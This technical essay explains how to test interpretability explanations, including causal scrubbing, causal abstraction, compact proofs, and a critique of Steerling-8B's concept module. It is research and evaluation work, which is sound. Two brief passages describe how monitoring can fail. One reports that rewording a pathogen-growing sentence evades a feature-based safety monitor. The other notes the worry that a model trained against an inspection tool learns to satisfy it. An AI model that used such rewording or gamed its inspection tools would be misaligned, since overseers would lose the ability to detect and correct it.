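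Some replacements damage the model so much that the test can't distinguish a good circuit from a bad one. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), one sufficiency test replaced about a thousand heads with values far from their normal output. The named circuit then did no better than a random set of heads or no heads at all. A tester should therefore include an empty circuit and a random one, and check that keeping more of the model helps. The same researchers later found a set of 189 heads that did better than the intact model, because the heads they had left out, on balance, worked against the answer. A description of the model should include the omitted heads, even though removing them improves performance.

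### Testing the meaning of each part

Sufficiency and necessity tests can establish that a set of components matters without testing the explanation of what each one does. Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, is stricter. Suppose the explanation is that a head passes on only whether the subject is plural. For each sentence with a plural subject, the tester replaces the head's output with its output on another such sentence, chosen at random. If the explanation is right, the model should do as well as before, whereas a rise in its loss means the head was carrying something else that mattered.

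The full method makes such replacements separately along every path from input to output. GPT-2 small has 24 attention and MLP blocks, and information can pass through or around each one, which gives about 17 million paths before counting individual heads. Miller and colleagues say this often makes the method intractable.

Causal abstraction compares the network with a proposed algorithm. Suppose the claim is that a network adds three numbers by adding the first two, then adding the third. The tester runs it on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6, then copies the activations said to hold 4 + 5 into the first run, replacing those said to hold 1 + 2. The algorithm would now calculate 9 + 3, so the network should answer 12. The strict definition in *Parasite Features* (2026) requires the network and the algorithm to agree in this way for every pair of inputs. In practice, researchers report the share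 of tested pairs on which the two agree.

The difficulty is deciding where the network holds the first sum. If it isn't in a particular group of neurons, researchers train an alignment map, which translates between the activations and the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves, under certain assumptions, that a sufficiently flexible map always exists, and shows that such maps can be learned even for networks that can't do the task. A flexible map can itself perform the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. The tester should therefore use a simple map, score it on pairs that weren't used to fit it, and try the same procedure on a network with random weights.

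### Coverage

A tester can measure what an explanation leaves out in at least three ways. They can run only the explained part and measure how much the model's loss rises, calculate the share of each logit that comes from the unexplained residual, or check how often the explained part makes the same choice as the full model. The last measure is usually closest to what a user cares about.

Averaging any of these measures can hide the important cases. Average loss could rise by only 0.01 because the loss rose by 10 on one token in a thousand, and those tokens might include every drug dose in the text.

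In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested the "Mary and John" circuit in GPT-2 small. With average replacement, the circuit scored 0.956 on the usual measure, where a score of 1 matches the model. It made the same choice as the model on about 99.5 percent of the prompts where the model gives the right name, but on only 15.2 percent of those where the model gives the wrong one.

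Overall agreement would not reveal this. The model was wrong on only 884 of 100,000 prompts, so the circuit agreed with it about 98.8 percent of the time. A program that always gave the correct name would agree with the model 99.1 percent of the time while reproducing none of its errors.

Some of the gap could arise because errors tend to be close calls, which a small disturbance can reverse. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with equally close correct answers. This narrowed the gap on several other tasks, but on this one a gap remained in every test.

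They also found some of what was missing. Adding the outputs of more attention heads at particular positions raised the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced from 14 to 75 percent on new prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a point. Similar random additions reached at most 41 percent. Part of the missing computation involved the object being given. For 137 of the newly reproduced errors, the researchers replaced the information that the added heads took from the object word, such as "bone", with what they would take from "snack". This restored the right name in 107 cases. So the original circuit explained well how the model finds the recipient, but it left out an influence that sometimes makes the model choose the wrong person.

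Auditors often want an explanation because of the model's errors. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for right and wrong answers, and requiring the circuit to give the same wrong answer as the model. A tester can also report agreement separately for any other group of inputs that matters, such as medical questions or requests the model should refuse.

### What a random sample can miss

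If an explanation makes no serious errors on 300 random inputs, the tester can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 1 percent. An explanation with a true failure rate of $p$ has a $(1-p)^{300}$ chance of showing no failures, which falls to 5 percent when $p$ is about 0.01. More generally, $n$ tests without a failure give a 95 percent upper bound of about $3/n$ on the failure rate.

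A set of 300 tests has only a 0.3 percent chance of including a behavior that appears once in 100,000 inputs. Yet a model that answers ten million prompts a day would show that behavior about a hundred times daily. Lowering the bound on the failure rate to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tests without a failure.

Small samples can also reverse a comparison. In *Through the Looking Glass*, tracing a prediction backward through the network produced a circuit that preserved 54 percent of 28 predictions, compared with 32 percent for a set of the same size containing the components that contributed most directly. On 150 predictions, the traced circuit preserved 60 percent and the other set preserved 65 percent. With 28 predictions, a result near one half has a margin of error of 19 percentage points, so the traced circuit's initial advantage could easily have been chance.

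All of these calculations assume that the test inputs resemble the ones people will care about. Testing an explanation on a million news articles provides almost no evidence about whether it still holds when someone is trying to manipulate the model.

### Choosing harder inputs

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) is a pseudonymous post from November 2026 that responds to the interpretability company Goodfire's argument that ordinary neurons are already readable. It argues that such results depend on the text used to obtain them. People want interpretability largely to anticipate unexpected behavior, and models may be easier to explain on familiar text. The post suggests testing with patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, random gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behavior, system prompts and attempts to bypass safeguards. It also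 proposes a useful minimum standard, which is that an explanation should help us predict what the model will do better than reading the prompt does.

The post contains no experiments, so it doesn't show that Goodfire's explanations fail on such inputs. Failure on gibberish also wouldn't refute a claim limited to ordinary English. But the post's point about scope is right, because an owner who tested only web text has evidence only about web text. A tester should report results separately for each kind of input instead of averaging them together.

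A tester can also search for inputs on which the explanation fails. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, reworded sentences to change which features activated in a sparse autoencoder or transcoder. In one example, the original sentence activated features about growing a pathogen, and a version with synonyms activated features about workplace culture. A safety monitor that relied on those features would have blocked the original sentence and allowed the reworded one.

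The search covered nine autoencoders and transcoders for five small language models. Replacing a single word left roughly 11 to 18 of the top 20 features the same, averaged over layers. Having another model rewrite the whole sentence left only about 5 to 14 the same. Some of these changes may accurately reflect the underlying model, which can also react to a synonym. Its next-token prediction changed for 21 percent of the one-word substitutions. A fairer test of the explanation would count only rewordings that leave the model's behavior unchanged.

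A search shows that an explanation can fail at least this badly, but a worse input may exist. To rule that out, researchers can use formal verification, which calculates limits that hold for every input in a specified set. For one sparse autoencoder on GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff proved that at least two or three of the top 20 features would survive, but couldn't guarantee more. The true worst case lies between that guarantee and the worst input their search found. Their calculations cover one layer at a time because verifiers can't yet handle a whole language model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which finds circuits with similar guarantees, reports the same limitation.

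### Scoring an explanation by the proof it allows

Compact proofs turn an explanation into a guarantee about the whole model. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 17 million possible inputs, few enough for a computer to measure a model's exact accuracy by trying them all. Someone who understands the model should be able to prove it is accurate with much less work.

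The models attend more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. The researchers used this to write proofs that work without checking most of the inputs. One relies on the model having to handle varied sequences correctly if it handles certain simple sequences of the same numbers correctly. Wherever the explanation didn't account for part of the model, the proof assumed the worst possible value for that part. This is harsher than zeroing, averaging or resampling, and it means that a poor explanation weakens the guarantee but can't make it false.

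| Method | Approximate operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simple sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention depends on a number's size | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Same, without using the fact that some parts barely vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second method needs about four million times less work than the first, and its guarantee is less than five points lower. The last two rows show that including a detail in the explanation doubles the guarantee for about the same amount of work. Both columns matter, because a one-line proof is enough to guarantee that accuracy is at least zero. Gross and colleagues also found that models whose attention followed the simple description more closely tended to get better guarantees from proofs of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the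 method for grading explanations of a model's mechanism, regardless of how researchers found them.

The main obstacle to using this proof method on larger models is small errors that follow no known pattern. If an explanation leaves 100 errors of 0.01 each, with random signs, they mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.1. But without a proof that they cancel, the guarantee has to allow for a total of 1.0. In the experiment, approximating several matrices separately made the worst-case error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. These models had one layer, one attention head and no MLP. A language model has dozens of layers through which such errors could build up.

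The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded this work, has since turned from proofs to estimates. It asks whether someone can estimate a model's accuracy from its weights at least as precisely as random testing does with the same amount of computing. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny networks for trying this. One has ten weights and finds the smaller of two numbers. The researchers used a handful of operations on its weights to calculate an error rate of about one in 13,000, which would have taken tens of thousands of runs to estimate by random testing.

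The largest network the researchers more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They have also worked hard on a network with 432 weights, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 percent accuracy. They can say roughly what five of its 16 neurons compute, such as the largest number seen so far, but they haven't been able to use this to produce a competitive estimate of the network's accuracy.

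Researchers have had more success with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that, for wide networks with random weights, calculations from the weights can estimate the average output more efficiently than testing on random inputs. This approach might eventually help with behaviors too rare to find by sampling. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by one of the paper's researchers, reports that methods using a model's internals estimate the probability of rare outputs better than simple sampling does.

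### Do people predict the model better?

An explanation may pass every test described so far and still be useless to the people who read it. To test whether explanations help readers, an experimenter can show two groups the same examples of a model's inputs and outputs, and give only one group the explanations. Both groups then predict what the model will do on new inputs. The benefit of the explanations is the difference between the groups' scores.

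The new inputs should come without explanations, because an explanation can reveal something about the model's answer. In Jacovi and Goldberg's fictional system, for example, highlighted punctuation reveals that an answer is wrong.

People can also predict a model well just by knowing the subject. If a model answers 90 percent of questions correctly, someone who knows all the answers will predict it 90 percent of the time without understanding how it works. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when a language model made the predictions, since it could score well on familiar datasets by solving the task itself. The experimenter should therefore include many questions that the model gets wrong, or edits whose effect depends on that particular model. A third group could receive explanations belonging to other inputs, to check that any benefit comes from the explanations' content.

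The groups have to be fairly large. Suppose each has 50 people, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The difference between two group averages then has a standard error of 2.4 points, so a benefit of less than about 5 points could easily be due to chance.

Using language models as the predictors, as Kim and colleagues did, costs less than using people and allows far more trials. It can show that an explanation contains useful information, but not that people can use it, because a language model can read thousands of feature descriptions in a few minutes. An owner who claims that people can understand the model still has to test that claim with people, preferably the loan officers, doctors or auditors who are supposed to rely on the explanations.

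## Worked test: a language model built on named concepts

Guide Labs released Steerling-8B in February 2026, announcing it as the first interpretable model that "can trace any token it generates" to its input, to concepts a person can understand, and to its training data (*Steerling-8B*, 2026). Madsen and colleagues are more careful in the technical paper they published in June. They define inherent interpretability as "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries" and say that this doesn't mean total mechanistic transparency. In an accompanying summary, they call Steerling "not a fully transparent model".

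To be fair, the tester should judge the company's claims by the paper's definition. But many users will have read only the announcement, so the tester should also check what each kind of tracing does in practice.

### From hidden states to concepts

Steerling-8B writes by filling in blanks. During training, it learns to predict randomly masked tokens. To generate text, the model starts with a block of 64 masks, fills in the position where it is most confident, and repeats until the block is full. It then moves on to the next block.

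The named concepts come from Atlas, a labeling system that Guide Labs built for the purpose. A language model wrote short tags for 44 million passages. The researchers grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded incoherent clusters, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. This left 33,732 labels. Nearly all are topics, such as Mediterranean cuisine, and about 80 describe tone. A smaller network then labeled the whole training corpus.

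The concept module sits between the last of the transformer's 32 layers and the output layer. It receives the hidden state $h$, a list of 4,096 numbers, and two small networks, $f$ and $g$, turn it into concept scores between 0 and 1:

$$k = \sigma(f(h)), \qquad u = \sigma(g(h))$$

The list $k$ has a score for each named concept, which the paper calls "known". The list $u$ has scores for 101,196 "unknown" concepts, which the model develops during training without labels. Each concept also has a vector, $K_i$ or $U_j$. The module multiplies each vector by its score, adds up the results, and calls whatever remains of the hidden state the residual:

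$$\hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat{u} = \sum_j u_j U_j, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$$

The output layer is linear, so the logit of token $y$ splits into the same three parts:

$$\ell_y = \hat{k} \cdot W_y + \hat{u} \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

Here $W_y$ is the output layer's row of weights for that token. If "sports" has a score of 0.8, and the dot product of its vector with the row for "goal" is 2.5, then "sports" contributes 2.0 to the logit of "goal". In the final model, only the 32 highest-scoring known concepts and the 128 highest-scoring unknown ones enter the sum, so a complete explanation of one logit is a list of at most 160 concepts plus a residual.

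### What the training rewards

Training minimizes four losses, all with equal weight in the main run:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}}$$

The first is the usual loss for predicting hidden tokens. The second compares the known concepts' scores with the Atlas labels. A label says that a concept appears somewhere in a chunk, but not where, so the loss uses the probability that it appears at least once among the chunk's masked tokens:

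$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t})$$

One token with a score of 0.95 satisfies the label, but so do 150 tokens with a score of 0.02 each, because $1 - 0.98^{150}$ is also about 0.95. This loss therefore doesn't teach the model which token a concept belongs to, which is a problem for a claim about tracing "any token".

The reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to supply what the labeled concepts leave out. If $\hat{k}^{\text{GT}}$ is the sum of the vectors for the chunk's labeled concepts, the loss is

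$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \lVert \hat{u} - (h - \hat{k}^{\text{GT}}) \rVert_2^2$$

averaged over the masked tokens. The independence loss penalizes linear correlation between the known and unknown parts, so that they don't carry the same information twice.

Guide Labs also took a precaution against concept leakage. Early in training, the program always replaced the model's known concepts with the labeled ones before making a prediction. It gradually did this less often, reaching half the time in the main run and zero in a further run of 150 billion tokens, called mid-training. Ending the replacement makes sense because users' prompts have no labels. But Madsen and colleagues explain that when the model predicts from its own scores, the language loss can push extra information into them. Although the concept loss keeps pulling the scores toward the labels, a tester would still want to measure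 leakage in the finished model.

### What the design costs

To find out whether the module makes models worse, the researchers trained ordinary models and concept models of many sizes, in both left-to-right and diffusion versions. They conclude that it makes models worse by a small amount that stays the same as models grow. They also fitted a curve to the small concept models and used it to predict Steerling's loss. The prediction was 2.61 and the actual loss was 2.72, which is fairly close for such a long extrapolation.

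The evidence about how much the concept design worsens performance is weaker than it seems. The computing budgets listed for ordinary and concept models overlap only between about $10^{19}$ and $10^{20}$ operations, although the paper describes the comparison as covering three orders of magnitude. Steerling used $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Predicting its loss from smaller concept models shows that concept models scale predictably, but it doesn't show how much better an ordinary model would have been. Measuring that would require training an ordinary eight-billion-weight model on the same data.

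Oddly, the fitted curves also show loss falling faster with computing for the concept models than for the ordinary ones, and levelling off at a lower value. For diffusion models, that value is 1.94 with the concept module and 2.66 without it. Taken literally, this means that the module eventually makes models better. The researchers more plausibly attribute the steeper slope to the smallest concept models being unusually bad. In the smallest, the concept module holds about 89 percent of the weights, compared with about 4 percent in Steerling.

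Steerling averages 51.6 percent on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 48.2 for LLaMA 2 7B and 49.3 for DeepSeek 7B, each trained with about twice as much compute. LLaDA 8B is a closer comparison because it is also a diffusion model, and it averages 61.8 with about twice as much compute. Steerling's main training run included little mathematics and code, so the module is not the only possible reason for the gap. The results suggest that a model with this module can be useful at this size.

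### Why the sum is always exact

According to the announcement, every prediction "decomposes exactly into per-concept contributions", but the sum also includes the residual. As with PRISM's prototypes, the arithmetic would be exact even if the concept vectors were random. Suppose the known concepts, unknown concepts and residual contribute 2, 1.5 and 0.5 to the logit of "goal". If random vectors changed the first two contributions to −3 and 1, the residual would become 6, and the total would still be 4.

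Madsen and colleagues note in an appendix that adding the three parts back together returns the original hidden state $h$. So deleting the concept module from the finished model and sending $h$ straight to the output layer would leave every output the same. This creates a problem for nativeness, the condition that the variables in an explanation be part of the computation.

Guide Labs can reply that edits to the concepts do change the output. Setting "sports" to zero lowers the logit of "goal" by exactly the predicted 2.0, provided the residual keeps its old value. If the program recalculates the residual after the edit, the residual puts back everything the edit removed. Holding the residual fixed is a reasonable choice, but it guarantees that the prediction will be exact, so the match is not a discovery about the model.

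*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier design, in which a module sent only the known and unknown parts to the output layer. The released model added the residual. To discourage the model from relying on it, training randomly dropped parts of it, at a rate of 10 percent in the main run and 30 percent in mid-training. So the concepts may well matter, but showing that they do requires measuring what they contribute.

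The individual contributions also depend on how the module divides the credit. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 perpendicular directions, so the 33,732 concept vectors have to overlap, although the paper says that the design avoids superposition by giving each concept its own vector. Different mixtures of concepts can therefore give the same sum. For example, if the vectors for "tennis" and "lawn sports" are nearly the same, the module can move credit from one to the other with almost no effect on the output. Two training runs could also credit different concepts for the same token, even with the same vocabulary. Fixing the concept library before training may therefore not eliminate the problem of equally good models with contradictory explanations, though Madsen and colleagues argue that it limits the problem.

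### Dropping the residual, then the unknown concepts

The natural test is to remove one part of the sum at a time and see how the predictions change. This is easier than most ablations because the module comes after the last transformer layer, so no later layer can compensate within the same prediction.

Guide Labs published the first step, in which dropping the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is good evidence that those tasks don't depend heavily on the residual. However, a model's predictions can get worse without much change in its multiple-choice scores, so a tester should also report how much the loss rises on ordinary text.

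Training a model without a residual from the beginning had a larger effect. In a trial with a backbone of about 1.5 billion weights, the model without a residual scored about 31 percent on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, while the model with one scored 36 percent. Guessing scores 25 percent, so the model without a residual had only a little over half the other model's advantage over guessing. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual for this reason. The two results are compatible because a model can benefit from a residual during training and need it less afterward.

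Neither result shows that the named concepts matter, because the reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to supply whatever the labeled concepts leave out. If Guide Labs had shuffled all the Atlas labels before training, the unknown part could have learned to compensate for the meaningless known part, and dropping the residual might still have done little harm.

A proposed next step is to drop the unknown concepts as well, so that the predictions depend on at most 32 named concepts. If the predictions stayed nearly the same, Guide Labs would have strong evidence for its boldest claim. That result seems unlikely, because topics can't determine exact words. "European geography" could raise the logits of "Paris", "Rome" and "Lyon", but the model would need other information to predict which city comes next, or when the next word is "the".

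A tester should also do the reverse and drop only the named concepts. If the model still predicts the same token 98 percent of the time, most outputs depend little on the concepts whose names users see. If it predicts the same token only 60 percent of the time, the named concepts matter a great deal, even though they can't produce the text alone. The tester should repeat this with average and resampled values in place of zeros.

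People or models can also name the unknown concepts after training. Guide Labs lists a February post called "Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B". Names added after training are post-hoc explanations and need the same tests as labels for sparse autoencoder features.

### A score of 95 percent with half the logit missing

Guide Labs' main measure of coverage is called concept contribution. For each prediction it is

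$$\frac{|\hat{k} \cdot W_y| + |\hat{u} \cdot W_y|}{|\hat{k} \cdot W_y| + |\hat{u} \cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon \cdot W_y|}$$

averaged over text the model hasn't seen. The announcement reports more than 84 percent, and the paper gives 87.6 percent for the mid-trained model.

The formula ignores plus and minus signs, so large contributions that cancel each other raise the score. If the known concepts contribute +10 to a logit, the unknown concepts −9 and the residual +1, the score is 95 percent, although the residual supplies half of the net logit of 2.

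The score can also be high when the concepts have no influence on which token ranks first. Suppose the known concepts add 10 to the logits of both "Paris" and "Rome", the unknown concepts add nothing, and the residual adds 1 to "Paris" and subtracts 1 from "Rome". The score for "Paris" is 10 out of 11, or 91 percent, even though only the residual puts "Paris" ahead. Adding the same amount to every logit never changes the probabilities, so a tester should measure how much each part contributes to the difference in logits between the chosen token and its closest alternative.

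The 87.6 percent score combines known and unknown concepts, so it doesn't show how much comes from concepts with human names. The score would be the same if known concepts supplied 10 percent and unknown ones 77.6 percent. A useful report would give all three shares separately, with and without signs.

### Do the names fit?

The paper tracks concept contribution and three other measures through training:

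| Measure | After main run | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Known concept alignment, from 1 to 5 | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

A concept loss of 0.002 may be less impressive than it looks, because it is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given chunk. On held-out text, the Atlas labeling network assigned about eight concepts per chunk. At that rate, a program that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have a loss of about 0.0022. Judging the published figure requires more decimal places and a baseline like this one.

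Guide Labs also reports an AUC of 96.2 percent for detecting known concepts, which is better evidence. AUC is the probability that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one. But there are so many concepts that, if the comparison is among concepts within a chunk, an average of about 1,300 unlabeled ones would still rank above each labeled one. Some of these may be present, since Atlas doesn't label everything, and a few very bad rankings could raise the average. Only the top 32 concepts enter the sum, so a tester should measure accuracy among those.

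The independence loss nearly doubled during instruction tuning, which means more overlap between the known and unknown parts. Whether the loss scales well depends on which of two curves is used to predict it. The curve based on compute alone predicted 2.16 for Steerling, and the actual 1.55 was better. The other, based on model size and amount of data, fitted the small models more closely but predicted 0.62, so the actual value was two and a half times worse. The paper's headline result uses the first curve. The loss also has no natural scale, because halving every number in the unknown part would cut it to a quarter without separating any concepts.

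Known concept alignment measures whether a concept's vector raises the logits of suitable tokens. A language model is given the concept's name, its description and those tokens, and rates the match. Steerling averages 3.77, a little below 4, the rating for tokens that "mostly" represent the concept. The training losses don't directly reward this match, so the result counts in the design's favor. However, the judge is the same Mistral model that wrote the tags and named the concepts, and it rates only a concept's effect on the output. The test would not detect a "France" concept that raises "Paris" and "French" but whose score goes up for any travel writing.

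People did take part in a separate study of the names. For each of 100 concepts, they saw words that were unusually common in chunks with that label. They found a clear concept in 55 percent of cases and called 17 percent incoherent. In a second stage, people rated how well various names fitted the words for 34 concepts. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts averaged 2.72. This is decent evidence that Atlas's names fit its categories well. But the study used labeled text, not Steerling's activations, so it can't show that the model's "France" variable means France.

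To test that, researchers would have to ask readers to predict Steerling's concept scores from the cards, with shuffled cards as a control. They would also check the exact scores for leakage. These tests are proposals too.

### Tracing outputs to input tokens

The paper defines input attribution by removal, with a mask replacing the removed token. According to the accompanying summary, Guide Labs also measures it this way. But the paper's method section uses integrated gradients, with the mask as the baseline.

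Removal and integrated gradients can give different answers. The usual form of integrated gradients moves every token from the mask to its real value at the same time. Suppose either "France" or "French" is enough to raise the logit of "Paris" by 4. Masking only one of them leaves the logit unchanged, so removal gives each word a score of zero, while integrated gradients divides the 4 between them. Both answers are reasonable, but only the removal score is the quantity the paper defines.

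If the program moves one token at a time and holds the others fixed, the two methods agree apart from errors due to rounding and the finite number of steps. The paper's formula could describe either version, so a tester would need to check the code. They could then mask each token in a few hundred prompts and compare the results with the tool's scores.

Only the two ends of the path from mask to token are states the model was trained on, although Madsen and colleagues say the whole path stays within such states. In between, the model receives mixtures such as half "France" and half mask, which its training text never contained. Masking whole tokens avoids this problem and is practical for short prompts, since a prompt of 200 tokens needs only 200 extra runs.

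### Finding similar training text

The claims about training data vary the most. The announcement says Steerling can trace tokens to the training data that "drove the output". Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) refers to "specific training documents that shaped it". Adebayo's essay *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024, updated March 2026) claims "full training data traceability". But the paper says "We do not claim training influence" and claims only to find text that the model represents as similar.

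The system searches about 11 billion chunks. It runs a piece of Steerling's output through Steerling and averages the hidden states into one list of 4,096 numbers. Each stored chunk has a list of 1,024 numbers from a different model, the Atlas labeling network, so a small network with about 15 million weights converts Steerling's list into that format before the search.

This departs even from the paper's modest definition, which requires similarity according to the model's own representations. Guide Labs tested the search index by searching for 1,000 chunks using each chunk's own stored list, and the right chunk was among the top ten results 96.8 percent of the time. This shows that compressing the index did little damage, but it doesn't test the translation from Steerling or whether the chunks affected the output.

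A simple control is to give the system text that Steerling didn't write, such as a newspaper paragraph. It would presumably find similar training chunks for that too, although they couldn't have caused Steerling to write it. Testing influence takes much more computation. A tester could train small models with and without the retrieved chunks, then compare the change in output with the effect of removing other chunks on the same topic. Until someone does this, it is safer to read the results as similar passages than as sources.

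### The transformer underneath

Even a perfect concept module would explain only the last step of the model's computation. Suppose Steerling answers a question about a drug dose, and the tool attributes the answer to "pharmacology" and "dosage". The user still wouldn't know how the model arrived at 50 milligrams instead of 500. That computation happens in the 32 transformer layers, before the module receives the hidden state. The module has about 4 percent of Steerling's weights, and most of the rest are in those layers.

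Ismail and colleagues describe using integrated gradients to trace a concept's score back to the input tokens. This could show that the score for "dosage" depends on the word "tablet", but not how the layers combined that word with everything else. The paper explicitly excludes the layers' computation from its claim, but the announcement is often misread as saying that tracing a token means knowing how the model chose it.

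### Steering is a different test

Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, says that users can add, remove and combine concepts to control what Steerling writes. The method adds the concept's vector to the hidden states at many transformer layers, rather than simply changing a score in the final sum. Later layers process the result, and we can't predict what they will do from the exact formula for a concept's contribution.

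The first results were mixed. Language-model judges rated text across 72 concepts, scoring the presence of the chosen concept and the quality of the text from 0 to 2 each. At the end of the main run, steering scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality, while putting the concept's name and description in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59. About a third of the concepts, mostly rarer ones, never activated however strongly the researchers steered toward them.

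Mid-training included practice with steering and raised the scores to 1.25 and 1.06, but the combined score of 1.15 was still about the same as prompting had achieved with the earlier model. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) reports that in common language models, one steering vector could produce four different behaviors at four strengths, and the sum of two vectors could produce an unrelated behavior. Those experiments weren't on Steerling, but they show why combinations of concepts need their own tests.

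### Criticism and outside checks

simulus, in *simulus shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, described Steerling as basically a diffusion model with a sparse autoencoder before the output layer. The post's main worry was that training the autoencoder to match labeled concepts could make the model look interpretable without those concepts causing its decisions. AI safety researchers sometimes call this kind of training "the most forbidden technique", because a model trained against an inspection tool may learn to satisfy the tool.

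Guide Labs' developers have replied that this differs from an ordinary sparse autoencoder because the concepts are labeled, are trained together with the model, and feed directly into the output layer, so each concept's effect on a logit is known. They are right about the design, and it addresses the concern that a concept score might not be connected to the output. But it doesn't show that the named concepts determine many outputs, because the unknown part and the residual also feed directly into the output layer.

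The weights and code are public, and *Steerling-8B Demo* lets visitors watch the model generate text. Running the model doesn't verify the published measurements, though, and nobody outside Guide Labs appears to have replicated them. An outsider could do most of that work without the company's permission. Testing the training data would be harder, since the search index alone takes up about 808 gigabytes.

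| Test | Status | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the residual from the finished model | Published for several benchmarks | A large rise in loss on ordinary text |
| Train without a residual | Published for a smaller model | A large loss of ability, which the researchers found |
| Keep only the named concepts | Proposed | Predictions little better than guessing common words |
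| Drop only the named concepts | Proposed | Almost no change in predictions |
| Rate concept names against labeled text | Published for 34 concepts | Wrong names rated as highly as the real ones |
| Predict concept scores from the cards | Proposed | Readers do as well with shuffled cards |
| Mask each input token in turn | Proposed | The tool ranks different tokens highest |
| Search with text Steerling didn't write | Proposed | Matches as close as those for its own text |
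| Retrain small models without the retrieved chunks | Proposed | No more effect than removing other chunks on the topic |

The last two rows count only against the claim that training documents "drove" or "shaped" an output. The paper's claim of similarity could still be true.

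## Worked test: the claim that ordinary neurons are already readable

Guide Labs built a new kind of model so that its parts would be readable. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the neurons in ordinary models have been readable all along. The essay drew a lot of attention, partly because Cammarata had helped establish the opposite view at OpenAI, where he and his colleagues published some of the original examples of neurons that seemed impossible to interpret.

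Goodfire has a commercial interest in whether ordinary neurons are already readable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial interest is a good reason to want outside tests, but it isn't evidence against the claim.

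### The cat, the car and the dogs

The best-known example of polysemanticity comes from InceptionV1, an early image classifier. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes the original description of a neuron that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Many researchers took it as a sign that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated features together. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now thinks they misread it and says the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

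If he is right, the neuron detects one thing, a V shape, and only the human labels "cat" and "car" are unrelated. This is easy to test, because the neuron should then respond strongly to a V on something else, such as a shirt collar, and weakly to a picture of a cat with the V edited out. The explanation also has to account for the neuron's response to cat legs.

The second famous example was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019. A car feature in one layer seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next. They concluded that the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, which later neurons would read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. Superposition is only useful if something can recover the overlapping features, as the readout did in the earlier example with three features and two neurons. He also knows of no other published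 circuit with the same structure.

### Neurons that grow offshoots

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron first detects one pattern during training and then spreads to related ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The finished neuron might look polysemantic, but each step makes sense when traced through training.

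Some of the neurons' apparent extra functions turned out to be errors in the inspection tool's analysis. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also seemed to activate in unrelated passages. The next word in those passages was often "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text.

If superposition is right, a network with too few neurons should represent unrelated features in the same neuron, whereas recursive generalization predicts coarser neurons, such as one car neuron that covers many kinds of car. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports the second pattern. He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were interpretable in the original, compared with 99 to 100 percent in the retrained version.

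This is the best evidence in the essay, because the improvements changed the result without adding neurons to the network. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mess, the mess should have remained. But the result depends on what counts as "easily interpretable", so a tester would want judges who don't know which version of the network they are looking at. An image classifier is also a favorable case, because it is trained to sort pictures into categories that people have already named, while a language model has to predict everything people write.

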